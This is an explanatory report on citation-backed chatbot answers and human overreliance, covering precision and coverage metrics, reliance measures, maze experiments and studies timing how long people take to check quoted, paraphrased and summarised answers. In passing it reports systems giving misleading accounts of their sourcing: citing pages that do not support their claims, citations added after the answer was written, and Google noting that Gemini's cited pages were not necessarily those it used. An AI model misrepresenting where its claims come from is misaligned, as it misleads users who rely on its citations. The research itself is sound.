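# Making AI-generated factual claims easy to check, and whether that reduces overreliance

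## What makes a claim checkable, and how overreliance is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer factual questions in fluent prose, and some of their claims are false. How hard a false claim is to catch depends partly on how it is presented. A short sentence next to the exact passage it came from may take seconds to check, while a long paragraph that ends with a link to a forty-page document may take half an hour, which few readers will spend. Verifiability is how easily and reliably a given person can find out whether a claim is correct. Overreliance is accepting an AI answer that is wrong.

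Making claims easier to verify might not reduce overreliance, since people can ignore even a good link or feel reassured just because it is there. Testing whether it does requires measuring both the quality of the answer and its citations and what people do with the answer.

### How a chatbot produces a cited answer

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offer developers a search tool for their models, and the tools work in much the same way. If a search looks useful for answering the user's question, the model generates one or more queries, and the company's software runs them and adds the results to the model's input. The model then generates an answer with citations that link passages to web pages. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the model can search several times within one request, and it skips the search for stable knowledge such as the fundamentals of science.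 Answers generated without a search have no search citations.

Google and OpenAI's citations give the page's address and title, and mark where the cited part of the answer begins and ends. The reader knows which page is cited for which sentence, but still has to find the relevant passage on that page. Anthropic also includes up to 150 characters of the source text, roughly one sentence. An exact passage like this is called a cited span, as opposed to the whole document.

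None of this guarantees a correct answer. The search may return a page that is mistaken, out of date or about something else with the same name. The model writes new sentences from what it retrieves, so it can misread its sources, combine them wrongly or add details from its training that appear on none of the pages. A system may also write its answer first and then look for pages to cite. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) tested a system that did this and found that its citations were more often irrelevant to their sentences than citations from systems that chose the source passages first. The paper also notes Google's statement that the pages Gemini cited were not necessarily the ones used to produce the response.

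### Claims and support

A claim is a single statement that a person can judge true or false by itself. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) illustrates this with the musician George Harrison. Nobody can judge "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is. Replacing "he" with "George Harrison" isn't enough, because he was 25 for only one year of his life. The sentence also has to specify the time, as in "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released."

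Under the usual test, which the same researchers supplied, a source supports a claim if one can truthfully say "according to this source, the claim holds". The test allows some inference. For example, a paragraph that gives Harrison's birth date (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports the claim that he was 25 when it was released, even though the paragraph doesn't contain the number 25.

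Worledge and colleagues give an example of a cited answer. A user asks for the diameter of Jupiter's largest moon, and the system answers that Jupiter's largest moon, Ganymede, has a diameter of 5,268 km. The answer cites two spans. One, from a NASA page, describes Jupiter's moon Ganymede as "the largest moon in our solar system", so it must also be Jupiter's largest. The other, from an astronomy education site at Caltech, reads "Ganymede has a diameter of 3270 miles (5,268 km)". The reader needs both spans to confirm the whole answer, because the first supports only the claim about which moon is largest and the second only the claim about its size.

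The Caltech span gives the distance as both 3,270 miles and 5,268 km, but 3,270 miles is about 5,263 km, so one figure is probably a rounding of the other. The difference is trivial for most purposes. The answer passes the support test because the span contains the figure 5,268 km, and it would still pass if that figure were a misprint.

### Precision and coverage

Two scores measure how well an answer's citations support its claims. Citation precision is the share of citations that support at least one claim in the sentence they accompany. Citation coverage is the share of sentences whose citations support every claim in the sentence. The Ganymede sentence gets full marks on both.

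A sample response in Anthropic's documentation gets full marks for precision but zero for coverage when judged only on the span it cites. The response is a single sentence saying that the mathematician Claude Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, with one citation to Wikipedia. The cited span gives Shannon's dates of birth and death and breaks off near the start of a list of his professions, without mentioning the town. Precision is one out of one because the citation supports at least one claim, the date. Coverage is zero out of one because the claim about the town has no support. The full Wikipedia article may well name the town, and a judge who read all of it would then give the sentence full coverage. But a user who reads only the span has good reason to believe the date but not yet the town.

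Precision alone is thus a poor guide to whether a reader can trust a whole sentence, and Worledge and colleagues regard coverage as the better measure of what users care about. But coverage alone is also inadequate. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) point out in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* that a system could cite every page on the internet after every sentence. The support would be somewhere among those pages, but no reader could find it.

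Precision figures from different studies are also not always comparable. Liu and colleagues, who call coverage "citation recall", use a stricter rule for precision. They count a citation that supports part of a sentence only if all the citations together support the whole sentence and no other citation supports it alone. Both Ganymede citations count under this rule, but the Shannon citation, again judged on its span, drops from full precision to zero.

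Neither score measures how hard the checking is. Worledge and colleagues measured this with what they call time to verify, the time people took to decide whether a sentence's citations supported it.

### Four questions behind one check

"Checking a citation" can mean several different things, and a user who has answered one question may wrongly feel that the others are settled.

Checking a claim includes confirming that its source exists. A language model working without search can generate a plausible reference to a document that nobody wrote. This is much less of a problem when the address comes from a live search, and opening the link usually shows whether the source is real.

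Precision and coverage concern whether the source supports the claim. A cited span makes this much easier to check, because the user only has to compare two short pieces of text and perhaps read the surrounding paragraph to make sure the span is not misleading out of context.

A cited span does very little to help a user judge whether the source itself is right. A user who doubts the stated diameter of Ganymede has to consult another source, and a user who doubts a medical claim may need training to know which one to consult. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately separate the question of whether a source supports a claim from whether the claim is true and whether the source is good. Worledge and colleagues assume that the pages they retrieved through Google were reasonably trustworthy, since judging reliability may require expertise and a comparison of several sources. These are sensible ways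 to limit a study, but they mean an answer can have perfect precision and coverage and still be false.

Both scores apply only to sentences that are present, so leaving out something important doesn't lower either one. One of the medical questions that Worledge and colleagues used was how often a person with diabetes should check their blood sugar. The source quotations included advice that the person may need to test throughout the day, and mentioned that one type of sensor takes a reading every five minutes. A condensed answer told the user to test as often as the doctor recommends and dropped both details, although both bear directly on "how often". Every sentence in such an answer could pass the support test. To notice the gap, the user would have to read the sources in full, which the answer was meant to make unnecessary.

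### Counting overreliance and underreliance

Suppose a chatbot gives a user 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. The user accepts 72 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer is right | 72 | 8 (underreliance) | 80 |
| AI answer is wrong | 14 (overreliance) | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. The user accepted 14 of the 20 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 70%, and rejected 8 of the 80 right answers, an underreliance rate of 10%. The same 14 mistakes are 14% of all 100 answers and about 16% of the 86 answers the user accepted, so a figure for overreliance means little unless the reader knows what the researchers divided by.

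This user decided correctly 78 times, accepting 72 right answers and rejecting 6 wrong ones. Someone who accepted everything without reading it would have decided correctly 80 times. The user rejected a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, so their scrutiny had some effect, but not enough to do better than accepting everything.

A person who accepts an AI's wrong answer may have already believed it, rather than been misled by the AI. Many experiments therefore ask participants for their own answer first, then show them the AI's and let them revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found some version of this procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Some researchers then analyse only the cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's, because only those cases show whether the participant switched to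 the AI's answer or kept their own.

The review also found that 13 of the 22 studies reported overreliance as a separate measure, while only eight did so for underreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that researchers often examine the two separately, although appropriate reliance requires a person to avoid both. Two possible changes to the user in the example illustrate the danger of looking at overreliance alone.

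| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Overreliance | Underreliance | Right calls (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original user | 72 | 14 | 70% | 10% | 78 |
| User who trusts everything less | 36 | 7 | 35% | 55% | 49 |
| User who spots more errors | 72 | 7 | 35% | 10% | 85 |

Two users can each halve their overreliance in different ways. One learns to tell wrong answers from right ones, while the other just rejects half of the answers they used to accept and ends up rejecting most of the chatbot's correct answers. A study that reported only overreliance would show the same improvement for both.

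*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) helps to separate these cases by dividing the rate at which people follow good advice by the rate at which they follow bad advice. In the table, this ratio is about 1.3 for both the original user and the distrustful one, and 2.6 for the one who spots more errors. The ratio can also mislead. A user who accepted only 8 of the 80 right answers and 1 of the 20 wrong ones would score 2.0, better than the original user, while getting almost no benefit from the chatbot.

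In a study by Bo and colleagues, three measures reduced overreliance on AI advice but also tended to reduce useful reliance. The study gave 400 online participants advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on two logic problems and two estimates of how many beans were in a jar. Some participants saw the advice with a reminder to verify it, some with uncertain words highlighted, and some with the final answer left implicit. On the logic problems, the drop in useful reliance was not statistically significant, and the reminder improved the ratio. None of the measures improved it on the jar estimates. The researchers deliberately left out questions of specialised fact, because participants who do not know such a fact cannot reason their way to it, so the results bear only indirectly on the checking of factual claims.

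### Judging the outcome or the strategy

All the counts so far depend on whether the AI's answer turned out to be right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and think it is the wrong standard, mainly because it judges people with hindsight. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on some task and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who defers to the AI is acting sensibly, but if the AI errs, the decision counts as overreliance under the outcome-graded definition. Fok and Weld add that two bank loan applications could be identical in every recorded detail and receive the same AI prediction, yet one borrower could repay while the other defaults. The same decision would then be appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. This second objection is weaker for factual claims, because their truth is usually fixed before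 anyone asks, but the problem of hindsight remains. If the Caltech page had misprinted Ganymede's diameter, a user who carefully read the span and believed it would count as overreliant.

Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate when a person accepts advice from an AI that they can expect to do better than they would, and rejects it otherwise. What the person can expect depends on what they know. If they know only that the chatbot is right 80% of the time and that they themselves manage 60%, they should accept all 100 answers in the example. Their outcome-graded overreliance would then be 100%, even though their strategy was sound. But they can't do better than 80% without information about individual answers, which a cited span can provide. When reading the span takes five seconds, accepting the answer without reading the span is much harder to defend as a strategy.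 This fits Fok and Weld's broader theory that AI explanations improve decisions only so far as they let people verify the advice.

Strategy grading is difficult in practice, though, because someone has to estimate how well the person and the AI would each have done on the question, given what the person knew at the time. An experimenter with an answer key can count outcomes directly.

Good reliance also doesn't guarantee good results. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, sorting images into 1,000 categories with help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both always know when the AI is right and do the work themselves when it is wrong. Alone, Avery is 80% accurate and Blake 50%. With the AI, Avery reaches 82% (the AI's 10%, plus 80% of the remaining 90%) and Blake reaches 55%. Their outcome-graded reliance is equally close to perfect, but their accuracy differs by 27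 points. Fok and Weld conclude that researchers should measure how well the person and the AI perform together, and should aim for complementary performance, in which the pair does better than either would alone.

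## The theory that AI advice helps only when people can verify it

Researchers have often reported that people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that these gains had appeared only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the best team. People in those experiments could have done even better by copying the AI's advice, so the experiments did not show complementary performance, where a team is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone.

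Fok and Weld's theory would account for this. They argue that explanations help only as far as they let people verify the answer, which most explanations don't do. In this research, an explanation can be a written argument, highlighted words or a line drawn on a picture.

### Why a drawn path helps

Suppose an AI states that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. A person can check this only by solving the maze, which makes the advice pointless, so in practice they either trust it or ignore it. Neither policy can produce complementary performance, and mixing them at random doesn't help. Someone who accepts a random half of the AI's answers ends up midway between the AI's accuracy and their own, and no other proportion does better than the more accurate of the two.

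If the AI also draws the route, the person can trace the line, accept the answer if the line never crosses a wall, and solve only the mazes where it does. This saves the person work when the AI is right and loses them only the time spent checking when it is wrong. Together they can do better than either would alone, even when the AI is worse at mazes than the person.

That is how Avery and Blake, the two imaginary image sorters, gained 2 and 5 percentage points from an AI that was right only 10% of the time. In general, if the AI is right with probability a, the person is right with probability h, and the person always knows which answers are right, their joint accuracy is a + (1 − a) × h. (The formula assumes that the images the AI gets wrong are no harder for people than the rest.)

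The example depends heavily on perfect verification. Suppose Avery and Blake recognise every right answer but spot only a share d of the wrong ones and accept the rest. Their accuracy becomes a + (1 − a) × d × h. To do better than working alone, Avery then has to spot more than 97% of the wrong answers, and Blake has to spot more than 89%. If Avery spots 80% of them, Avery's accuracy drops to about 68%, compared with 80% unaided. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, Avery benefits from spotting even a few of its errors, and spotting half raises Avery's accuracy from 80% to 88%. A very inaccurate AI is useful only if people can check its answers almost infallibly, as they can with a maze.

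Most explanations that researchers have tested describe how the AI reached its answer. A program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might list the factors that weighed most, such as age. The list shows what influenced the prediction but not whether it is correct. According to Fok and Weld, such explanations can mislead by giving a credible reason for a wrong answer or a bad reason for a right one. In the second case, the person may reject the right answer, and even if they don't, they still have to solve the problem from scratch. These explanations can expose a blatant mistake, as when an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, but Fok and Weld think such cases are rare.

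They also argue that, for a single decision, an explanation doesn't have to be faithful, that is, to describe accurately how the AI reached its answer. So if a cited page settles whether a claim is true, the user can check the claim just as well when the system wrote it first and found the page afterwards.

### Finding an answer and checking one

Fok and Weld compare the maze to what computer scientists call NP-complete problems. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving these, but anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. One example is colouring a network of dots with three colours so that no two connected dots share a colour. There are about 206 trillion ways to colour thirty dots, and each added dot triples that number. Checking one colouring only requires looking at each connecting line once.

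The comparison is loose, because solving an ordinary maze isn't NP-complete and a computer can solve a large one almost instantly. But a person takes much longer to search a large maze than to follow a line drawn through it, and the theory depends only on that difference.

Checking a path through a maze is also one-sided, because it can prove that a route exists but not that none does. If the path crosses a wall, another may still work. Citations have the same limitation. A reliable page that names someone's birthplace can confirm or refute a claim about it, but a page that doesn't mention it leaves the claim unsupported and possibly true. A claim that something has never happened is harder to check, since no single passage can establish it.

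Fok and Weld suggest that a small change to the question can make an explanation useless. They imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI has to say which is closest to the start. They expect that drawing the path to the chosen exit would no longer help, because the person would know nothing about the other two. They think drawing the shortest path to each exit would help, though the person would still have to trust that each path really was the shortest. They haven't tested either prediction. They also expect partial help to have some value, since a drawing that covers 90% of a route might make checking easy enough to improve the result.

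Psychologists who study groups found a similar pattern decades earlier. Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis reported in 1986 that a group working on mathematical problems needed only one member who had the right answer and could demonstrate it to the others. Laughlin and John Adamopoulos had earlier listed the conditions for such a demonstration. The group must share a system of words or mathematics and have enough information to reach the solution. The member with the answer needs the ability, motivation and time to show it, and the others must know enough to recognise it as correct. This last condition limits how much a citation can help a lay reader of specialist material, even when the cited passage is short.

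### A birthplace and a film review

The same type of explanation can work for one question and fail for another. In Fok and Weld's first example, an AI answers "Where was Albert Einstein born?" with "Ulm, Germany" and highlights the relevant words in a biographical passage. If the source is trustworthy, those words are all the reader needs to check the answer.

In the other example, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that most influenced its answer. The review praises the special effects, then complains about the characters, and ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted phrases all appear in the review, but the AI is wrong because the right answer depends on the review as a whole. To verify the answer, the reader has to read the review, which the AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

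Many factual claims are as easy to check as the birthplace, but others are closer to the review. A reader can check "The report gives a start date of May" against one line of the report, but may have to read all of it to check "The report is broadly favourable". A well-chosen quotation could also make a wrong summary look right.

### The table of studies

As evidence, Fok and Weld classify 29 experimental results from 25 papers by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's advice and whether the human-AI team achieved complementary performance.

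| | Complementary performance | Unclear whether the explanation helped | No complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation enables verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation doesn't enable verification | 0 | 3 | 21 |

In the three unclear cases, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but this was also true when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

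The pattern has no exceptions, which is partly a reason for caution, because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations enabled verification after the results were published. Some of their decisions are debatable. Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people written arguments about multiple-choice questions on long documents, which Fok and Weld count as not verifiable, and the arguments didn't help. When Samuel Bowman and colleagues let people discuss long multiple-choice questions with an AI, it did help, and Fok and Weld count that as verifiable. A conversation may well make checking easier, since people can ask for the evidence they need, but it can also just be more persuasive.

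Two of the five successes, Bowman's experiment and one by Mina Lee and colleagues, involved interactive explanations of this kind. If both belonged in the lower row, the table would show three successes out of three with verification and two out of 26 without it. Verification would still look very helpful, but no longer necessary for complementary performance.

The two rows also differ in other ways. Four of the five successes involved answering questions, and the fifth involved a maze. Of the 24 results in the lower row, 18 used explanations that showed which features or words most influenced the AI's output, often for predictions about income, crime or lending. Perhaps participants did better in the upper row because the questions had definite answers that people could reason about. The table can't separate this from the effect of verification.

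The maze result supports the theory less strongly than its place in the table suggests. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) compares the accuracy of people who had the AI's answer and a drawn path with that of people who had only the answer. Doing better than the second group doesn't show that people with the path beat both the AI and an unaided person.

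Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reject the theory more directly in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They argue that an explanation can be useful without revealing the answer, for instance by prompting people to make better use of what they already know. A warning that the AI is unreliable doesn't help a doctor verify its answer, but it could lead her to give more weight to her own examination of the patient.

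Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Fok and Weld's table lists the experiment as a failure on both counts, but Guo and colleagues estimate that highlighting the words that influenced the AI's prediction raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13). In a second experiment, on the sentiment of product reviews, the effects of the explanations ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1.

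This result counts against the broad claim that explanations are useful only when they enable verification. It is weaker evidence against the claim about complementary performance, because the AI in the hotel experiment was much more accurate than the participants, so they could improve just by deferring to it. Highlighting words at random also raised accuracy, by 7 points, so much of the benefit probably didn't come from which words were highlighted.

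Guo and colleagues also prove that a perfectly rational person who already has all the details of a case learns nothing from an explanation the AI derives from those details. Such an explanation can help only because people have limitations, such as overlooking things. The proof applies less to citations, since a retrieved passage often contains information the user didn't have.

### The maze experiments

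Vasconcelos and colleagues treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the benefit of being right. When checking takes about as much effort as doing the task, many just accept the answer. On this view, earlier AI explanations failed to reduce overreliance because they didn't make checking much easier.

To test this, the researchers ran five studies with 731 online participants in the United States. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one of them. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Easy mazes were 10 squares by 10, medium ones 25 by 25, and hard ones 50 by 50. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the route crossed a wall. Participants first practised with feedback,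 so they saw the AI make mistakes, and then worked without it. Overreliance was the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that they accepted.

The table gives the main estimates. A positive number means more overreliance in the first condition than in the second. The numbers are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not in percentage points. An interval that excludes zero indicates a reliable difference.

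| Comparison | Mazes | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation vs highlighted route | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| No explanation vs highlighted route | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| No explanation vs highlighted route | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written route vs highlighted route | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written route vs highlighted route | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
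| Bonus of $0.01 vs $0.50 per correct maze | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The highlighted route reduced overreliance when the mazes were hard, but made no clear difference when they were easy enough to solve at a glance. The researchers had also predicted a reduction for medium mazes but didn't find one. They suggest that these mazes weren't hard enough, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

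The format of the explanation mattered as much as its presence. Some participants got the route in words ("left, up, right, up") beside the maze. These directions contained the same information as the highlighted line but were tedious to follow, and they did not reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation. This suggests that a complete citation for a factual claim could be useless if it is laborious to follow.

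In a study with 114 people, overreliance was also lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. The same study again compared the highlighted route with no explanation, and the estimate was 2.47. The estimates for payment and highlighting come from separate statistical models, so they can only be compared roughly, but making the check easier seems to have reduced overreliance more than raising the reward did.

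An exploratory study with 15 participants made mistakes even more obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. No participant accepted a wrong suggestion. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to go along with an AI when they know it is wrong. But the participants didn't have to check the route themselves, because the blue line marked the error for them. A real system that could mark its own errors this reliably could correct them instead.

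The last study measured how much people valued the explanations by letting 76 participants trade part of a 100-credit reward for one. On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits (roughly two cents) for a highlighted route than for a written one. They also valued highlighted routes more on medium mazes than on easy ones.

These experiments are well designed, but a maze is an unusually favourable case. Everything needed to check the answer was on the screen, and every wrong answer came with an explanation that contained a visible error. A false factual claim, by contrast, can come with a source that supports it. The stakes were also low, and some participants enjoyed the mazes, which may have made them more willing to check.

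### When checking pays

To illustrate the cost-benefit idea, let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that a check would catch the error, L the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and c the effort of checking, measured in the same units as L. Checking is worthwhile when p × d × L is greater than c.

Suppose d is 0.8, L is $10 and c is $0.20, about what 20 seconds is worth to someone who values their time at $36 an hour. If 10% of answers are wrong, a check saves 80 cents on average and is worth making. If only 1% are wrong, it saves 8 cents, which is less than it costs. The break-even error rate is 2.5%.

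More accurate systems therefore give users less reason to check. The table shows what happens when a user applies the rule to 1,000 answers, assuming that a caught error does no further harm.

| Answers that are wrong | Does the user check? | Wrong answers accepted | Overreliance | Cost of checks and errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 20 of 100 | 20% | $400 |
| 2.4% | No | 24 of 24 | 100% | $240 |
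| 1% | No | 10 of 10 | 100% | $100 |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 2.4%, the user accepts 24 wrong answers instead of 20, because they have stopped checking. They are still better off, since they save $200 worth of time. But if each accepted error also costs the user's employer $100, the employer's losses rise from $2,000 to $2,400.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse this conflict in a more general mathematical model. Their version of the rule also includes the effort of redoing a task after catching an error and the chance that the worker then gets it wrong. They show that a better AI can make some perfectly rational workers less valuable to their employer, because it leads those workers to delegate more and check less. They also find that two workers who differ only slightly in how well they catch errors may make opposite choices,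 one checking the AI's work and the other accepting all of it. Because these results come from a model, they show that rational neglect is possible but not how common it is.

Some professional guidance already uses a version of this reasoning. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) quotes Opinion 512, an American legal-ethics opinion, which lets lawyers check an AI tool's output less when earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results."

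Making answers easier to check can restore the incentive to check them. With 1% of answers wrong, the user in the example should check if it costs less than 8 cents, or about eight seconds of their time. A cited span might be quick enough to check, but a link to a long document wouldn't be. The difficulty also varies between people. *Alignment Debt* (2025) points out that poor internet connections, expensive mobile data, paywalls and a shortage of local reference sources make verification harder, so the same citation can be worth checking for one user and not for another.

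Users rarely know p, however, and an average can hide large differences between answers. A system that is wrong 1% of the time overall may be wrong far more often about obscure people or recent events, where checking would still be worthwhile.

### Whether people engage at all

A rival view is that people fail to engage with explanations, however little effort it takes. Fok and Weld mention this as one possible reason for the many disappointing results. Its supporters hold that people rely on quick, intuitive thinking, anchor on the AI's answer, and treat the presence of an explanation as a reason to trust the AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study by Malin Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no real content increased trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones did. If this view is right, shortening a check from a minute to five seconds would change little,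 and designers would have to interrupt people to make them think, an approach called cognitive forcing.

The maze experiments count against the strongest form of this view. Participants saw the same AI make the same kinds of mistakes, but their overreliance changed with the explanation's format and with the payment. The written routes also didn't increase overreliance, which they would have done if any explanation inspired trust. People checked even in the studies that paid no bonus for correct answers, so they had some other reason to want to be right.

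But the cost-benefit theory is hard to refute, because its supporters can often find a cost to explain a result. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed in an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues because one task was too easy and the explanations in another were too complicated. They also suggest that cognitive forcing works by raising the cost of relying on the AI, which would make the rival view's best evidence support their own. These readings may be correct, but a fair test would first have to measure the cost of checking and then use it to predict who would check.

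The two views may also apply to different situations. The maze participants had been shown that the AI made mistakes, and they had nothing else to do. Someone who asks a chatbot a question in the middle of other work may never have caught it in an error, and may not think about checking long enough to weigh the effort involved. Even in the laboratory, Vasconcelos and colleagues found in pilot tests that details as small as adding a progress bar or giving the AI a name affected the results.

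## How quoting, paraphrasing and summarising change the time needed to check

The examples in the last section assumed how long a check takes. Worledge and colleagues at Stanford University measured this time for cited answers to factual questions and found that it depends heavily on how far the answer departs from the wording of its sources.

Cited answers can be placed on a scale between a search engine and a chatbot without search. The search engine shows passages from its sources and leaves the reader to work out the answer, while the chatbot works out an answer and shows no sources. The scale has five forms of answer.

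| Form | What the reader gets | How a sentence relates to its cited text |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts | A list of passages copied from the sources | It is the cited text |
| Quoted | Word-for-word quotes, joined by a few other words | Same words, in quotation marks |
| Paraphrased | The same information, reworded | Nothing added and nothing left out |
| Entailed | A summary, or a conclusion drawn from the sources | Nothing added, but details may be missing |
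| Abstractive | Free writing with some citations | May add claims that the cited text doesn't support |

A paraphrase and its source imply each other. An entailed sentence follows from its source, but the source may contain more information. Most earlier systems that cite sources, such as DeepMind's GopherCite, are designed to produce entailed sentences.

### One question in three forms

One of the study's questions asks whether the films *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division* (2006) have directors from the same country.

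The quoted answer is four quotes in a row. Two of them link each director to his film. The others describe Enrique Dawi as "an Argentine film director and screenplay writer" and Reg Traviss as "a British film director and writer". The quotes give the reader every fact needed to answer the question but don't state the answer.

The paraphrased answer doesn't give it either, and the rewording obscures the two most important facts, the men's nationalities. It describes Dawi as "recognized for his contributions to Argentine cinema" and Traviss as "known for his work in the British film industry". Either description could fit a foreigner, so a careful reader has to go back to the quotes.

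The entailed answer is a single sentence that begins with "No" and identifies Dawi as Argentine and Traviss as British. This is what the user wanted, and it is right judging by the quotes alone. But the sentence cites only three of the four quotes and omits the one that gives Dawi's nationality. One of the cited quotes calls his film Argentine, but that doesn't establish that he is, so the citations don't fully support the answer.

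### How the researchers timed the checks

The study used 480 questions of four kinds: real Google searches, searches that also asked for an explanation suited to a third-grader, questions that required combining facts from several sources, and medical questions from consumers.

Seven systems answered the questions. The researchers built five, one for each form, and gave all five the same source quotes for each question. In the sixth, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered without sources, and a Google service called Vertex then searched for citations. The seventh was the version of Google's Gemini available to the public in August and September 2024.

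After a screening test, the researchers recruited 31 annotators through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Fourteen returned for a second round, which covered GPT-4 with Vertex and Gemini. No annotator checked citations for the same question in more than one form. The annotators saw each sentence beside its sources, with the cited quotes highlighted, and decided whether the sources together supported everything in it. A timer ran until they answered. Because people read at different speeds, the researchers divided each time by that annotator's average for quoted sentences, so a relative time of 2 means the annotator took twice as long as their average for a quoted sentence.

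This procedure removed much of the usual effort of checking, since annotators didn't have to open a page or search it for the right passage. The guidelines also told them to trust that every quotation was word for word. An ordinary reader can safely do that only if software has compared the quotations with the sources, as it had in this study.

The annotators also earned $16 an hour for checking, while ordinary users often don't check. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people in its user study hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every platform. The Stanford times measure how long a check takes, but not how many people would do one.

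### Slower checks and more useful answers

Paraphrasing alone added over 40% to the time needed to check a sentence. Sentences from GPT-4 with Vertex took up to three times as long to check as quoted ones. Checking time also increased for sentences that their citations fully supported, so the increase wasn't only due to annotators spending longer on unsupported claims.

Differences of this size could change whether a sentence is worth checking. In the last section, a user who got one wrong answer in 100 had reason to check only if checking took less than about eight seconds. If that user took six seconds to check a quoted sentence, a paraphrased one would take more than eight, and the slowest kind about 18.

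But annotators also found the freer forms more useful. They rated how well each answer seemed to address the question on a scale from 1 to 3, without having to check whether it was correct. Worledge and colleagues report that perceived usefulness was over 200% higher for GPT-4 with Vertex than for the extracts. The largest possible increase on the raw scale, from 1 to 3, is 200%, so the figure presumably refers to a rescaled score, and the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

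The benefit of rewording depended on the question. For the medical questions and those that combined several facts, paraphrased answers took longer to check than quoted ones and seemed no more useful. Usefulness rose only when the system could summarise or draw a conclusion. Paraphrasing did help with explanations for third-graders, because few sources are written for children. For example, one quoted answer about the Episcopal Church included the word "bicameral".

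Times per sentence also make summaries look slower to check than they are, because summaries are shorter. Summarised ("entailed") answers averaged 33 words, compared with 57 for quoted answers and 60 for paraphrased ones. Timings of whole answers with a citation for every sentence were noisier, but summaries took about as long to check as quoted answers, or longer. Their shorter length therefore apparently does not make them quicker to check than quotes.

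### How well the citations supported the answers

Citation coverage also fell as the answers moved further from their sources' wording. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows the share of sentences with citations that lacked full support.

| System | Citations per cited sentence | Sentences without full support | Cited sentences without full support |
|---|---|---|---|
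| Quoted | 1.19 | 10% | 3% |
| Paraphrased | 1.33 | 11% | 8% |
| Entailed | 1.90 | 15% | 12% |
| Abstractive | 1.75 | 24% | 15% |
| GPT-4 with Vertex | 3.14 | 57% | 30% |
| Gemini (2024) | 1.00 | 83% | 44% |

The quoted and paraphrased answers failed at almost the same overall rate, but in different ways. About two-thirds of the failures in quoted answers were sentences with no citation, which a reader can notice at a glance. In most of the paraphrased failures, the citation supported only part of the sentence, and a reader has to compare the whole sentence with the cited source to discover that.

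Among sentences that needed a citation, coverage was 43.4% for GPT-4 with Vertex and 15.0% for Gemini. Both figures describe systems from 2024 and aren't estimates for current products. The differences in checking time between quoting, paraphrasing and summarising may last longer, since they depend partly on how people read.

All these figures are about whether the cited sources support the claims, not whether the claims are true. The researchers also didn't test whether the citations helped anyone reject a wrong answer, so the study doesn't measure overreliance.

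### Why rewording slows the reader down

With an exact quote, the reader only has to check that it means the same thing in its original context, which it usually does. When the researchers reviewed 1,383 citations in quoted answers, they found three real precision failures, all quotes taken out of context. In one, the source was an exam question that listed statements about India's constitution and asked which were correct. The answer presented one of the statements as fact.

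Readers have to compare a paraphrase's meaning with the source's and check the reasoning behind a conclusion. When asked which of two films had the older director, Gemini gave the directors' birth years as 1956 and 1937, then picked the film whose director was born in 1956. A reader could confirm both years without noticing that Gemini had chosen the younger director.

The number of citations probably affects checking time too, since GPT-4 with Vertex had the most citations per sentence and its sentences took the longest to check. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini never gave more than one citation per sentence, and its sentences still took longer to check than those from any of the researchers' own systems.

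### Choosing the quotes before writing

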